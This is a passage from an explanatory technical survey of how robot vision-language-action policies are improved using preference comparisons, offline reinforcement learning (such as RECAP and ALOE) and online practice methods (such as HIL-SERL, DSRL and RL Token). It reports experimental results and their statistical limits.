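Here $z_0$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, which measures how far the policy has moved overall. A desirable action scores well only if its probability has risen by more than that. The method doesn't need paired actions from the same situation, and it labels only a short stretch as undesirable instead of the whole episode. That stretch may not include the mistake, though. If the robot gripped a part crookedly and the operator stepped in twenty seconds later, the grip still counts as desirable.

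Two neighbouring action bins stand for almost the same movement, but the model assigns them probabilities as separate tokens. Xia and colleagues therefore set the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ by the error in the movement itself. A desirable action gets more weight the further the policy's prediction is from it, and an undesirable action gets more weight the closer the prediction is to it.

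On four simulated tasks, with 50 episodes of supervised practice each, the new method raised average success from 40.5% to 48%. Copying the corrections, as DAgger does, gave 39%. DPO did worst, at 37%, probably because its rejected actions were artificial, made by adding random noise to the policy's own actions. A real robot then had to grasp a square and fit it over a stick, with 20 practice episodes and 20 trials per condition. Success rose from 65% to 85%, but that is only four more successes and could be chance. The researchers also tested the robot after moving the stick, changing the tablecloth or changing the stick's colour. Over all 80 trials per method, the starting policy succeeded 25 times, copying the corrections 22 times and the new method 45 times, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

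Xia and colleagues tested only models that output actions as tokens. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, work with flow-matching models and go to some trouble to get true pairs:

1. When the operator sees a mistake, the robot rewinds to a point just before it began. The operator chooses how far back to go. The recording of the mistake becomes the rejected trajectory.
2. A headset shows the operator the camera image from that earlier moment, and the operator puts the objects back to match it.
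3. The operator steers the robot through the right movement from there, which becomes the preferred trajectory.

The two recordings start from the same state and then diverge, so later states on the bad path have no recorded good action for comparison. For each of these states, the software constructs one, a smooth curve that leads back to the good path. One correction thus yields many comparisons, each about a single action chunk. Rewinding can undo a misplaced pencil case but not a spilled drink, so the operator still has to step in before anything irreversible happens.

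For the missing probability, Wu and colleagues use the flow-matching loss as a stand-in, as *CrossVLA* does. They take the reward of a chunk to be $\frac{\beta}{2}(\ell_{\text{ref}} - \ell_\theta)$, where ℓ is each policy's error in predicting the directions towards that chunk. This inherits the weakness of the stand-in, which is only a bound. They also repair the flaw that let −1 and −4 pass for +2 and −1. For each of the two chunks they add a term

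$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log \sigma(r) + \log \sigma(-r)\big)$$

which is smallest at *r* = 0 and grows in both directions. In the worked pair, with *r* as β times the log-ratio, these terms add 1.393 for the values +2 and −1 but 1.407 for −1 and −4. The difference is small here, and it grows as the policy drifts further.

The researchers tested FlowPRO on four two-armed tasks: packing cosmetics, capping a pen, inserting a USB plug and filling a pencil case. For each result, they trained three policies separately and ran each 100 times, far more than is usual on hardware. FlowPRO had a higher success rate than DAgger, GRAPE's whole-episode loss and Amin and colleagues' method, which learns from estimated advantages.

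*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds preference pairs from the same state without resetting the robot. For each moment of a human takeover, the policy receives the observation and generates the chunk of actions it would have carried out, but the robot doesn't execute it. The operator's next ten actions, which last a third of a second, count as preferred to the first ten in the policy's chunk. Fifty takeovers with 2 to 5 seconds of human control each can yield thousands of such pairs. The method assumes that the operator's actions are always better, which is doubtful. For example, late in a takeover, when a plug is already lined up, the policy's chunk might have been just as good.

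A Bradley-Terry model, *F*, learns to score chunks from these pairs. The policy itself stays frozen. At each generating step, the software first estimates where the flow is heading, $\hat A = A^\tau + (1-\tau)\,v_\theta(A^\tau, o)$, and then bends the step towards a higher score:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^\tau + \delta\,\big(v_\theta(A^\tau, o) + \lambda\, \nabla F(o, \hat A)\big)$$

This method needs the slope of the score but not a probability. Two further losses limit the slope's steepness and keep it near zero around demonstrated actions, so that the guidance stays weak during routine movements.

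The researchers tested the method on a real Franka arm with Ethernet, USB, SATA and charger plugs, 50 trials for each.

| Method | What it learns from, after 50 demonstrations per task | Success in 200 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Nothing further | 69% |
| QGF, guidance by a critic | Success labels on 50 failed attempts and the demonstrations | 76% |
| FlowDAgger, which learns the starting noise | Takeovers | 78.5% |
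| Imitation of the takeovers | Takeovers | 84.5% |
| PreferenceFlow | Takeovers, paired with the policy's own chunks | 90.5% |

The improvement over the starting policy is clear, but the lead over copying the takeovers is only 12 successes in 200 trials and could be due to chance. The table also doesn't prove that preferences work better than success labels, because the critic was trained without any takeovers, so its data included no corrections from the moment when the plug was a millimetre off.

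### Comparisons without people

People have time to make only so many comparisons, so several groups have a model make them instead. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) show Google's Gemini three frames from each of two recorded segments and ask which segment shows the task done better. Collecting 10,000 answers took about ten hours. They then train the policy on these answers using a method related to DPO that needs no reference policy.

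Gemini's labels were wrong in 20 to 30% of cases. Training on them still gave an average success rate of 70% on four simulated tasks, compared with 78% for training on correct labels and 52% for imitating the same recordings, about half of which were failures. Random errors do limited harm in the Bradley-Terry model. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, a pair that everyone would judge the same way looks like a 75 to 25 split, so the fitted gap between the two scores shrinks to log 3, about 1.1, but keeps the correct sign. Systematic errors are more dangerous, as they are with success detectors. The largest drop was in sweeping a puck into a hole, from 84% success with correct labels to 65.5%. On a physical arm, the method did better than the alternatives tested at lifting a banana and opening a drawer, but each task had only ten trials.

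Other methods avoid asking a general model about each pair. *VLP* (2025) builds comparisons from the language descriptions of tasks, trains a preference model on them and uses that model to annotate simulated tasks. *VLA-ATTC* (2026) makes good and bad actions by interfering with the generation steps of a flow-matching model, then trains a critic to tell them apart. It outperformed its baseline on a real arm. However, DPO with noisy actions did poorly in Xia and colleagues' tests, which is a reason for caution, because a critic that has seen only artificial mistakes may not recognise the ones a robot really makes.

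Fine-tuning can also use preferences between written descriptions instead of between movements. Some robots use one model to write a short description of the next sub-task and another to carry it out. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) scores how well these descriptions match the movements that follow, and trains the first model to prefer the better matches. The resulting movements were about as good as after full supervised fine-tuning. People working next to the robot would also have a more reliable description of what it is about to do.

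### Manner, comfort and taste

In all these robot tests except FDPP's, the main aim was a higher success rate, which success labels also measure. Preferences add more when a robot can complete a task successfully in several ways and someone cares which one it uses.

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated benchmark to measure this separately. It has 312 tasks and 37 preferences of three kinds. Each instruction states both the task and the preference, and the software grades how well each attempt satisfies the preference, at 0, ¼, ¾ or 1. Failed attempts get 0. The table gives average results for π0.5, a successor to π0, with examples for putting a mug on a table.

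| Kind of preference | Example | Success before fine-tuning | Satisfaction before | Satisfaction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Keep away from one part of the table | 97.5% | 24.4% | 85.4% |
| Skill | Turn the handle outward | 100% | 25% | 76.7% |
| User profile | The user likes to protect surfaces, so use a coaster | 19.1% | 19.1% | 85.2% |

For motion and skill, satisfaction before fine-tuning is exactly a quarter of the success rate. This would happen if every successful attempt scored ¼, so the model probably did the task in its usual way and ignored the preference. It would have scored nearly full marks if graded only on success.

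The improvement came from supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of each preference, without any comparisons, and it was narrow. In room layouts the model hadn't trained on, average satisfaction across all three kinds of preference fell from 82% to 28%. A policy that had learned two preferences separately satisfied both together in only 25% of attempts. When a preference contradicted the task, the robot did the task in a third of attempts, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in the rest.

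Li and colleagues restrict the benchmark to preferences that people can put into words and software can measure. An engineer can usually turn a preference of this kind, such as keeping clear of a vase, into an instruction or a reward, so nobody needs to compare videos to teach it to the robot. GRAPE does something similar by changing its cost functions. In real trials, the version with strict collision costs hit things in 30% of attempts, compared with 53% for the supervised model. The version that favoured short paths finished in fewer steps but collided in 58% of attempts.

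Comparisons are useful when people can recognise what they want but can't specify it. A person being helped into a coat can say which of two attempts felt gentler, though no sensor reading defines gentleness. The same is true of personalised driving. Two trips may both be safe and on time, but on one the car brakes later and follows the car ahead more closely. One passenger finds that trip brisk and another finds it alarming, so a reward averaged over both would suit neither. Each passenger would have to compare trips, and the car would need limits on speed and following distance that preference data can't change.

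Chen and colleagues needed 1,024 comparisons for each preference in FDPP, which is a lot to ask of one person. At five seconds per pair of images, this takes about an hour and a half. If each comparison requires watching two ten-minute episodes of box assembly, the same number takes 341 hours at normal speed and 34 hours at ten times that speed. An operator can label success at a glance, and has to look at the scene anyway before resetting it. Success labels also provide comparisons without extra work, since 30 successes and 10 failures make 300 pairs in which the better episode is obvious.

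Success labels also suit robots that still fail often. If a robot fails one attempt in five, its owner wants fewer failures before gentler movement, and a critic can use success labels directly to estimate the robot's chance of finishing the task. No person compared two episodes in any of the real-robot experiments described here. The comparisons came from takeovers, written cost functions or another model, and the people who will live with the robots have so far had little say in how the robots move.

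## Learning from recorded attempts with offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on episodes that robots have already recorded, usually a mix of human demonstrations, attempts by earlier versions of the policy, and corrections by operators. The aim is a policy that does the task better than the one that made the recordings. This is possible because most episodes are part good and part bad. If one episode has a clean grasp but a clumsy pour, and another has the reverse, a policy can do better than both by learning the grasp from the first and the pour from the second.

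The simplest approach, filtered imitation, copies only the successful episodes. It therefore copies any clumsy actions in those episodes and learns nothing from the good actions in failed ones. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods often improve slowly or soon stop improving. Robots improved significantly more when a critic's scores for actions guided the training.

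A large fleet can still reach high success rates without a critic. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the robots imitate only their own successes, but their failures determine which parts of those successes the policy trains on most. For each failed episode, the software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It then searches the successful episodes for the best-matching passages, typically ten, and the policy trains on those more often. If robots keep fumbling a lid, the policy gets more training on lids going on properly. The final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials, depending on the task. They had a head start, because the initial policy had already been trained on expert demonstrations and corrections. The three-second window also misses mistakes the robot made much earlier, which a critic can find.

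### Values for actions that nobody tried

A critic can score situations or actions. The action value $Q(o,a)$ is the return to expect if the robot takes action *a* now and follows its policy afterwards. Critics often learn it by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next moment:

$$Q(o_t,a_t) \;\leftarrow\; r_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\, Q(o_{t+1},a')$$

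The action $a'$, which the policy in training would take next, may be unlike any in the recordings. The network still outputs a value for it, and no recorded outcome corrects that value if it is wrong.

Training then moves the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates, which tend to be overestimates. Suppose ten possible grasps all have a true value of 0.5, and the critic's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The grasp that looks best will have an estimated value of about 0.8 on average. If the robot could practise, it would try this grasp, succeed half the time and correct the estimate. In offline training the estimate stays at 0.8, the policy moves towards the grasp, and the update above passes the inflated value back to earlier moments. The underlying problem is called distribution shift, a mismatch between the actions in the data and the actions that the new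 policy selects.

### Conservative values, weights and labels

One remedy is to make the critic pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning, for example, adds a training penalty that lowers the value estimates for actions missing from the data. Another way is to train several critics and use the lowest of their estimates. Where data is plentiful, the estimates are similar, so taking the lowest changes little. For an untried action, the estimates might be 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Using 0.3 makes the policy less likely to favor that action.

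Weighted imitation avoids the question by copying only recorded actions. In advantage-weighted regression (AWR), each recorded action counts in the imitation loss with the weight $e^{A/\beta}$, where *A* is its advantage. *ALOE* proves that, with enough data, this leads to the reweighted policy from the first section. AWR also suits flow-matching models, because it multiplies their usual loss by the weight and doesn't require computing an action's probability. The drawback is that much of the data barely affects training. Suppose half the actions have an advantage of 1 and half have an advantage of −1, and β is 0.5. The weights are then 7.4 and 0.14, so the higher-advantage half gets 98% of the total weight. Amin and colleagues object that this amounts to a kind of filtered imitation.

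They prefer to condition the policy on the advantage. The policy learns to imitate every recorded action, good or bad, and its input includes a label that tells the two apart. When the robot works, its input always contains the label for good actions. If *I* stands for that label, Bayes' rule gives the policy that results:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\,\frac{p(I \mid a,o)}{p(I \mid o)}$$

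Suppose a robot grasped a handle straight in 40% of the recordings and crookedly in 60%. If 70% of the straight grasps and 20% of the crooked ones were labeled good, then 40% of all grasps were labeled good. A policy given the good label as input then grasps straight in 0.4 × 0.7 / 0.4 = 70% of attempts.

A technique called classifier-free guidance can strengthen the effect after training. At each generating step, the software computes the direction of the flow with the label and without it, then exaggerates the difference by a factor *w*:

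$$v = v_\theta(A^\tau, o) + w\,\big(v_\theta(A^\tau, o, I) - v_\theta(A^\tau, o)\big)$$

Setting *w* = 1 gives the labelled policy. In the example, *w* = 2 would raise the share of straight grasps to roughly 89%. Amin and colleagues found that high settings push the movements to the edge of what the model has learned and can make them too aggressive. The team mostly leaves *w* at 1 and sometimes uses values between 1.5 and 2.5.

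Training can also combine weights and labels. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a robot policy that won the online round of a clothes-folding contest. Its training used high-advantage moments more often and also gave the policy the advantage as an input.

### How RECAP works

RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", is the method behind π*0.6. Physical Intelligence published it in November 2025 and presented it at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026. The labels enter during pre-training, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, where about 30% of the actions count as good. Supervised fine-tuning on the target task follows, with every action labelled good. The robot then practises in one or more rounds:

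1. The robot attempts the task many times and people judge each outcome. In some episodes an operator steps in to correct mistakes.
2. The researchers fine-tune a value function on all the episodes of this task so far, including those from earlier rounds.
3. The value function yields an advantage for each recorded action. The software turns it into a line of text, "Advantage: positive" if it lies above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. An operator's corrections always get the positive label.
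4. The researchers fine-tune the policy to imitate all of this data with the labels in its input. They leave the label out 30% of the time, so that the network also learns the unlabelled directions that guidance needs.

In steps 2 and 4, training restarts from the pre-trained networks rather than the previous round's networks, while the recordings accumulate across rounds. Amin and colleagues found that restarting this way prevents drift over several rounds.

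The value function has the same design as the policy but a smaller backbone, with 670 million parameters. It learns from this reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

The return from any moment in a successful episode is minus the number of steps left, and it is far lower in a failed episode because $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. The network assigns a probability to each of 201 bins spanning the possible returns, and the value is the average of the bins weighted by those probabilities. The distribution can therefore show that a risky moment may lead to either a quick finish or a failure.

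The value function learns to predict the total reward recorded from each moment to the end of the episode, which is called a Monte Carlo estimate. Training never requires estimating the value of an untried action, so the errors that such estimates cause in TD learning can't arise in the same way. However, the learned values describe average performance across all the recordings, which come from demonstrators, old policies and recent ones.

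To find the advantage of an action, the software looks 50 steps ahead in the recording, which is one second of movement:

$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{49} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts 300 more steps, so $V(o_t)$ is −300. The robot takes 50 steps, for a total reward of −50. If the value function then predicts 230 more steps, the advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = +20, because the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If it predicts 270 more steps, the advantage is −50 − 270 + 300 = −20, because the robot has made only 30 steps' worth of progress.

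The threshold for a positive label varies by task, so an action with an advantage of +20 may not get one. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions in the robot's own attempts count as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they raised it until only about 10% of the actions counted as positive. The policy then learned to associate the positive label with the quickest movements.

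Once trained, a RECAP policy doesn't need the value function, so it runs as fast as the original model. Labelling adds 5 to 10% to the training time. The method transfers easily to other models because it changes only the input. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies it to GR00T, Nvidia's robot foundation model, on humanoid robots for shops, without changing the network's architecture.

### What RECAP achieved

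Compared with the same model after supervised fine-tuning, practice with RECAP more than doubled throughput on the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding diverse laundry, and roughly halved the failures. For espresso, Amin and colleagues needed only one round of practice, with 414 autonomous attempts and 429 that included corrections. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except diverse laundry, which they measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest of the 11 kinds of garment. In a separate demonstration, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

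On T-shirts and shorts, the success rate was already near its maximum before practice, but throughput rose by 50% over two rounds. The robot learned only from its own attempts, because it had become so fast that operators had trouble correcting it.

Another experiment targeted a single fault, the robot's tendency to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The researchers laid the shirt flat in a position that often led to this fault, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The paper attributes this to autonomous practice alone. However, the appendix to its first version lists 658 episodes with corrections for this experiment, in addition to about 1,000 autonomous ones, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the robot's own practice.

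Amin and colleagues also trained policies with AWR and with a version of PPO, using the same data from the T-shirt and shorts task. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but folded slowly. PPO stayed stable only when each update could change the policy very little. Neither improved much on supervised fine-tuning, and RECAP had by far the highest throughput. The AWR policy may have been slow because AWR's weights still let ordinary movements influence training, whereas RECAP's positive label covered only the best tenth.

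All the data came from RECAP's own practice, which its developers regard as a slight advantage for AWR and PPO because good policies had collected it. But the comparison is uneven because only RECAP started from a model pre-trained with advantage labels. The results therefore favour the whole RECAP recipe over the alternatives, without showing that labels work better than weights in the final stage.

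Amin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. People still have to judge outcomes, reset the scene and make corrections. The robot discovers new behaviour only through randomness in its policy or from an operator, whose corrections aren't always the best actions. The researchers chose the bins, the thresholds and the rule for labelling corrections because they worked, without systematically testing alternatives. The policy learns only between batches of episodes.

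### When the value function memorises

RECAP's value function needs enough episodes to learn from. Tests by other groups suggest what happens when it has too few, but they used reconstructions of the method. *RePO-VLA* (2026) notes that the official code wasn't available when its comparison began.

*SimPT* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of training on the same fixed set of simulated episodes, with supervised fine-tuning alone as the baseline. The starting policy attempted each of seven tasks from 240 different starts. Whenever it failed, a motion planner with exact knowledge of every object's position took over from an earlier moment in the attempt and finished the task. The baseline and the four methods each had 1,400 test trials.

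| Training on the same recordings | Average success |
|---|---|
| None beyond supervised fine-tuning | 67.3% |
| DPO with supervised fine-tuning | 63.1% |
| FlowPRO | 71.9% |
| RECAP | 76.5% |
| HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections | 82.1% |

RECAP helped, but copying the corrections helped more. Conditions were unusually good for copying, since the planner rescued 98.9% of the failed attempts and its corrections were unaffected by fatigue or distraction. The table also counts only successes and leaves out speed, which was RECAP's greatest strength in Amin and colleagues' work.

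Wang and colleagues attribute part of RECAP's shortfall to overfitting. A value function trained on an episode may memorize how it ended. In the first section's example, a crooked grasp lowered the value from 0.8 to 0.5, and that drop identified the grasp as a mistake. A value function that had memorized the failure would assign a very low value from the first image, so the value wouldn't drop at the grasp and the mistake would go undetected.

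The researchers added cross-fitting, in which a network scores only episodes it wasn't trained on, and smoothed the values over time, because random jumps between neighbouring images also produce false advantages. In simulation, average success rose from 76.5% to 79.4%. On a physical robot inserting an Ethernet cable, it rose from 72% to 96%. That is six more successes in 25 trials, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but cross-fitting takes less work than collecting more episodes.

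### ALOE and the value of single actions

RECAP's value estimates can also go out of date. Suppose a phone slipped 300 times under earlier policies, which recovered in 20% of cases, and 100 times under the current policy, which recovered in 80%. A Monte Carlo value function trained on all 400 cases learns the average recovery rate of 35%, which greatly underestimates the current policy's chance of recovering. Stanford CS 224R lists TD learning as a likely improvement on RECAP for large models, and *ALOE* tests it on real robots.

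Its critic estimates $Q(o,a)$ for a whole chunk of 50 actions. The update has the same form as the TD rule above, except that it looks 50 steps ahead and adds up the rewards in between. The value estimate at that later step uses a chunk generated by the current policy, so the critic learns the rewards to expect if the robot follows that policy. TD learning can also combine information from separate recordings. If one recording ends with the phone well aligned when an operator takes over, and another shows a success from a similar position, the critic can use the second to assign a high value to the alignment in the first.

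The long jumps matter because temporal-difference learning passes information back one update at a time. A phone-packing episode can last 2,000 steps. Moving back one step at a time, the final reward would need up to 2,000 updates to reach the beginning, but with jumps of 50 steps it would need only 40. In tests on this task, the longer jumps raised throughput from 53 to 83 phones an hour. The success rate rose from 70% to 85%, but with 60 trials for each setting, that difference could be due to chance.

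ALOE thus reintroduces the danger of untried actions, which it counters with pessimism and weighted imitation. Two critics score each chunk, and ALOE uses the lower score. The advantage of a recorded chunk is this score minus the average score of chunks that the current policy generates in the same situation. The policy then imitates the recorded chunks with AWR's exponential weights, which the software caps so that no single chunk dominates. When sorting objects it hadn't trained on, the robot succeeded 70% of the time with the lower score, compared with 45% when ALOE averaged the two critics' scores.

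The comparison covered four two-armed tasks, with 60 trials for each result. All the methods started from π0.5, and the AWR and RECAP versions both used Monte Carlo values.

| Task | Imitation only | DAgger | AWR | RECAP | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 5% | 43% | 65% | – | 80% |
| Folding laundry | 15% | 43% | 52% | – | 59% |
| Sorting products | 5% | 82% | 80% | – | 87% |
| Assembling a phone's accessories | 10% | 55% | 80% | 70% | 95% |

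ALOE did best on every task. Its lead over AWR on laundry and sorting is too small to mean much by itself, but its lead averages 11 points across all four tasks, which is unlikely to be chance. The gains were largest on the two phone tasks, where a few millimetres determine success or failure. This fits the idea that scoring individual actions helps most when small differences between actions matter.

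The comparison with RECAP covers only one task and uses a reconstruction that lacks RECAP's special pre-training, so it doesn't show that ALOE would beat π*0.6. It does cast doubt on the claim that labels work better than weights, because AWR finished ahead of RECAP when both used the same kind of value function, though the margin could be due to chance.

The simpler Monte Carlo values also predicted returns better than the success rates suggest. Their rank correlation with the returns that the current policy went on to earn was 0.91, compared with 0.93 for ALOE's values. Both sets of values evidently distinguished attempts that were going well from those going badly. But training requires comparing different actions in the same situation, which this correlation hardly tests. In one recording, the Monte Carlo version gave a high advantage to a gripper closing on nothing.

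ALOE's extra precision requires more computing time, because a VLA with about 3 billion parameters must generate new action chunks each time the critic is updated. RECAP's value function learns from the recordings alone. This simplicity is attractive for long tasks with thousands of episodes, but for short, precise tasks ALOE's critic looks worth the extra computation.

### How far training gets without new episodes

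All of the best real-robot results above relied on new attempts, so they don't show what the original recordings can do by themselves. Amin and colleagues found that pre-training with advantage labels and then fine-tuning on demonstrations, which uses no new attempts, gave better policies than ordinary supervised training. But new attempts then more than doubled the throughput of those policies on espresso and diverse laundry. In *SimPT*, one batch of attempts by the starting policy added 9 points with RECAP and 15 with copied corrections.

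The formula for labelled policies shows why one batch has a limited effect. The label multiplies an action's probability by $p(I \mid a,o)/p(I \mid o)$, and the numerator can't exceed 1. If 40% of the actions in a situation have the positive label, no action can become more than 2.5 times as likely. A useful regrasp that the robot uses 2% of the time can rise to 5% at most. If the robot practises again with the new policy and trains only on the new attempts, a second round can bring the regrasp to 12.5%, a third to 31% and a fourth to 78%. RECAP also keeps the older recordings, which slows this growth. A stricter threshold speeds up the growth, since the limit is tenfold when only 10% of actions are positive, but it leaves fewer positive examples to learn from.

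*Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that RECAP improves slowly and depends on an exceptionally strong starting model. The arithmetic supports both claims, at least for behaviour the robot seldom shows. An operator's correction avoids this limit by adding an action the policy might never have found.

ALOE's progress from round to round is consistent with this. On phone packing, the success rate rose from 5% to 10% after the first round, then to 15%, 45%, 65% and 80%, so training on the first batch alone would have looked like a failure. Accessory assembly improved faster, from 10% to 65% in one round, but operators supplied as much as 81% of the recorded frames on that task, a share that later fell to 6%.

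The content of the recordings matters as much as their number. The training data in *Learning to Fold* began with very clean demonstrations, without failures or recoveries. Advantage methods made the folding neater on the first try, but the policy could learn little from such data about rescuing a ruined fold. *RePO-VLA* instead deliberately causes slips and displaced objects, then records the corrections. A policy's ordinary attempts contain fewer severe failures, so they are less useful for learning to recover from them.

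*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured each training stage separately on eight real tasks, from pouring to folding boxes, using small diffusion networks rather than VLAs. Imitation gave an average success rate of 67.8%, and rounds of offline training raised it to 91.8%. The largest gains were on box folding, from 48% to 96%, and on pouring, from 48% to 92%. The offline stage still used about 566 new attempts per task, or 6.5 hours of robot time. After online training with about 434 more attempts per task, the robots succeeded in every test trial.

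## Reinforcement learning while the robot practises

Online reinforcement learning updates the policy while the robot is still gathering episodes, which can shorten the cycle of recording and retraining from weeks to minutes. The robot soon tries out what it has learned, and this tests the critic's estimates. Lei and colleagues reached 100% success this way in the final stage of RL-100, but with small networks. With a VLA, the same approach can mean changing billions of weights based on perhaps a hundred attempts.

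### Why a large model is hard to train during practice

Training takes far more memory than acting. Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores four numbers for every weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, a model with 3.3 billion weights needs about 53 gigabytes, not counting the memory used to process images. The robot also needs the same network to choose its next movement, so acting and training compete for the processors. Dong and colleagues, who had two Nvidia H200 GPUs, found it quicker to alternate between acting and training than to run both at once.

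An episode also carries little information. It may end in a single success label, while each action chunk contains hundreds of numbers, any of which could have caused a failure. As the section on costs explained, an update that harms the policy also makes the next episodes worse, and the critic then learns from those episodes.

Some methods get round this by leaving the VLA frozen and training something small beside it. An older approach does without a VLA altogether.

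### HIL-SERL: a small network and a human helper

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains a separate small network for each task. Each network starts with a pre-trained image encoder but no training in how to move. An operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and corrects it with a hand-held controller, often at first but seldom later.

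The method is off-policy, so old recordings stay useful. Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and corrections, and the other half from the robot's practice. A critic learns the action value $Q(o,a)$ by temporal-difference learning, and the policy learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big(Q(o,a)\big) + \alpha\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)$$

The entropy *H* measures how varied the policy's actions are, so the second term keeps the robot trying different movements.

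HIL-SERL reached 100% success on all twelve separately trained tasks, which included seating a memory card, fitting panels of an IKEA shelf and whipping one block out of a Jenga tower. Imitation with the same amount of human data averaged 49.7%. HIL-SERL also averaged 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for imitation. Most tasks needed 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but threading a timing belt over two pulleys took 6 hours. Luo and colleagues advise operators to keep corrections short, because long takeovers that end in success make the critic overestimate the value of the situations that preceded them.

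These results are remarkable for networks that start with random movements. But a network trained this way can do only one task, and it doesn't use what a VLA has learned from thousands of hours of demonstrations.

### DSRL: choosing the noise

A flow-matching model has no randomness left once it has its starting noise, so for an observation *o* and noise *w* the frozen model is an ordinary function:

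$$a = f(o, w)$$

Normally the noise *w* is drawn at random each time. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL), which trains a small network to choose *w* instead. Suppose half of all noise draws send the arm round an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and the right-hand route usually knocks over a glass. The small network can learn to pick noise that sends the arm left, without changing the model.

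Training treats the model as part of the robot. The small network's "action" is the noise, and almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can improve that choice. This removes the missing-probability problem, because the small network can output a simple bell curve over noise, and it avoids sending gradients through the generating steps. DSRL only has to feed noise in and read actions out, so it would work even on a model whose weights the developer keeps secret.

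In the implementation that Xu and colleagues describe, the small network also picks only 32 numbers of noise, which the software repeats for all 50 actions in a chunk. The version of π0 in these experiments outputs 32 numbers for each action, or 1,600 per chunk.

Different noise can lead to nearly the same movement, and one variant of DSRL exploits this with two critics. The first, $Q^A$, learns the value of real movements. It can therefore learn from demonstrations too, although nobody recorded any noise for them. The second, $Q^W$, learns the value of noise by minimising

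$$\big(Q^W(o,w) - Q^A(o, f(o,w))\big)^2$$

The software can draw any number of noise samples, compute the movements they would produce and look up the values of those movements without moving the robot. On a simulated assembly task, this halved the practice DSRL needed.

Wagenmaker and colleagues used the simpler version with one critic for the real-world tests with π0. After 80 episodes, the robot turned on a toaster in 18 of 20 trials, up from 5. After 65 episodes, it put a spoon on a plate in 19 of 20 trials, up from 15, though that gain could be chance. A smaller diffusion policy, trained on ten demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl, succeeded in 9 of 10 trials after about 40 episodes, up from 2.

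Later work has varied how the small network learns. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026) compares three algorithms and finds that advantage-weighted regression does best when attempts are scarce, but soft actor-critic outperforms it when they are plentiful. Soft actor-critic relies on a critic and rewards variety, as HIL-SERL does. *OGPO* tests a stronger form of DSRL that draws several noise vectors, keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and imitates past successes.

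All these versions depend on which actions the frozen model can already produce. If no noise input makes the robot push a plug firmly enough, choosing the noise better won't get the plug in.

### RL Token: a small network that edits the actions

Xu and colleagues also freeze the VLA during practice, but their small network changes the actions themselves. To do that it needs to know what the VLA has recognised in the camera images, and the VLA's internal activity is far too large for a small network to learn from quickly. The researchers therefore compress it in advance. An encoder squeezes the activity vectors $z_1, \dots, z_M$ into a single vector $z_{\text{rl}}$, the RL token, and a decoder tries to rebuild each of them from the token and the ones before it:

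$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{M} \big\| d(z_{\text{rl}}, z_{1:i-1}) - z_i \big\|^2\Big)$$

The decoder can do this well only if the token keeps most of the useful information. The researchers train the encoder and decoder on demonstrations of the task, use the same demonstrations to fine-tune the VLA, and then freeze everything.

In practice, the VLA proposes a chunk $\tilde a$, and the small network outputs its own chunk *a* after receiving the token, the state of the robot's joints or hand, and the proposal. It learns to minimise

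$$-Q(x,a) + \beta\, \| a - \tilde a \|^2$$

where *x* is the token together with the robot's state. The first term favours movements that the critic rates highly, and the second penalises departures from the proposal. If the critic's estimate rises with slope *g* in some direction, the best departure in that direction is $g/2\beta$. The robot therefore stays near the VLA's proposal where the critic sees nothing to gain and moves further away where it does.

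Before the critic has learned anything, the small network could copy the proposal and never learn to act by itself. The software therefore blanks out the proposal in half the training examples. Because the network is tiny compared with a VLA, with two layers of 256 units for most tasks, it can train many times on each new piece of data.

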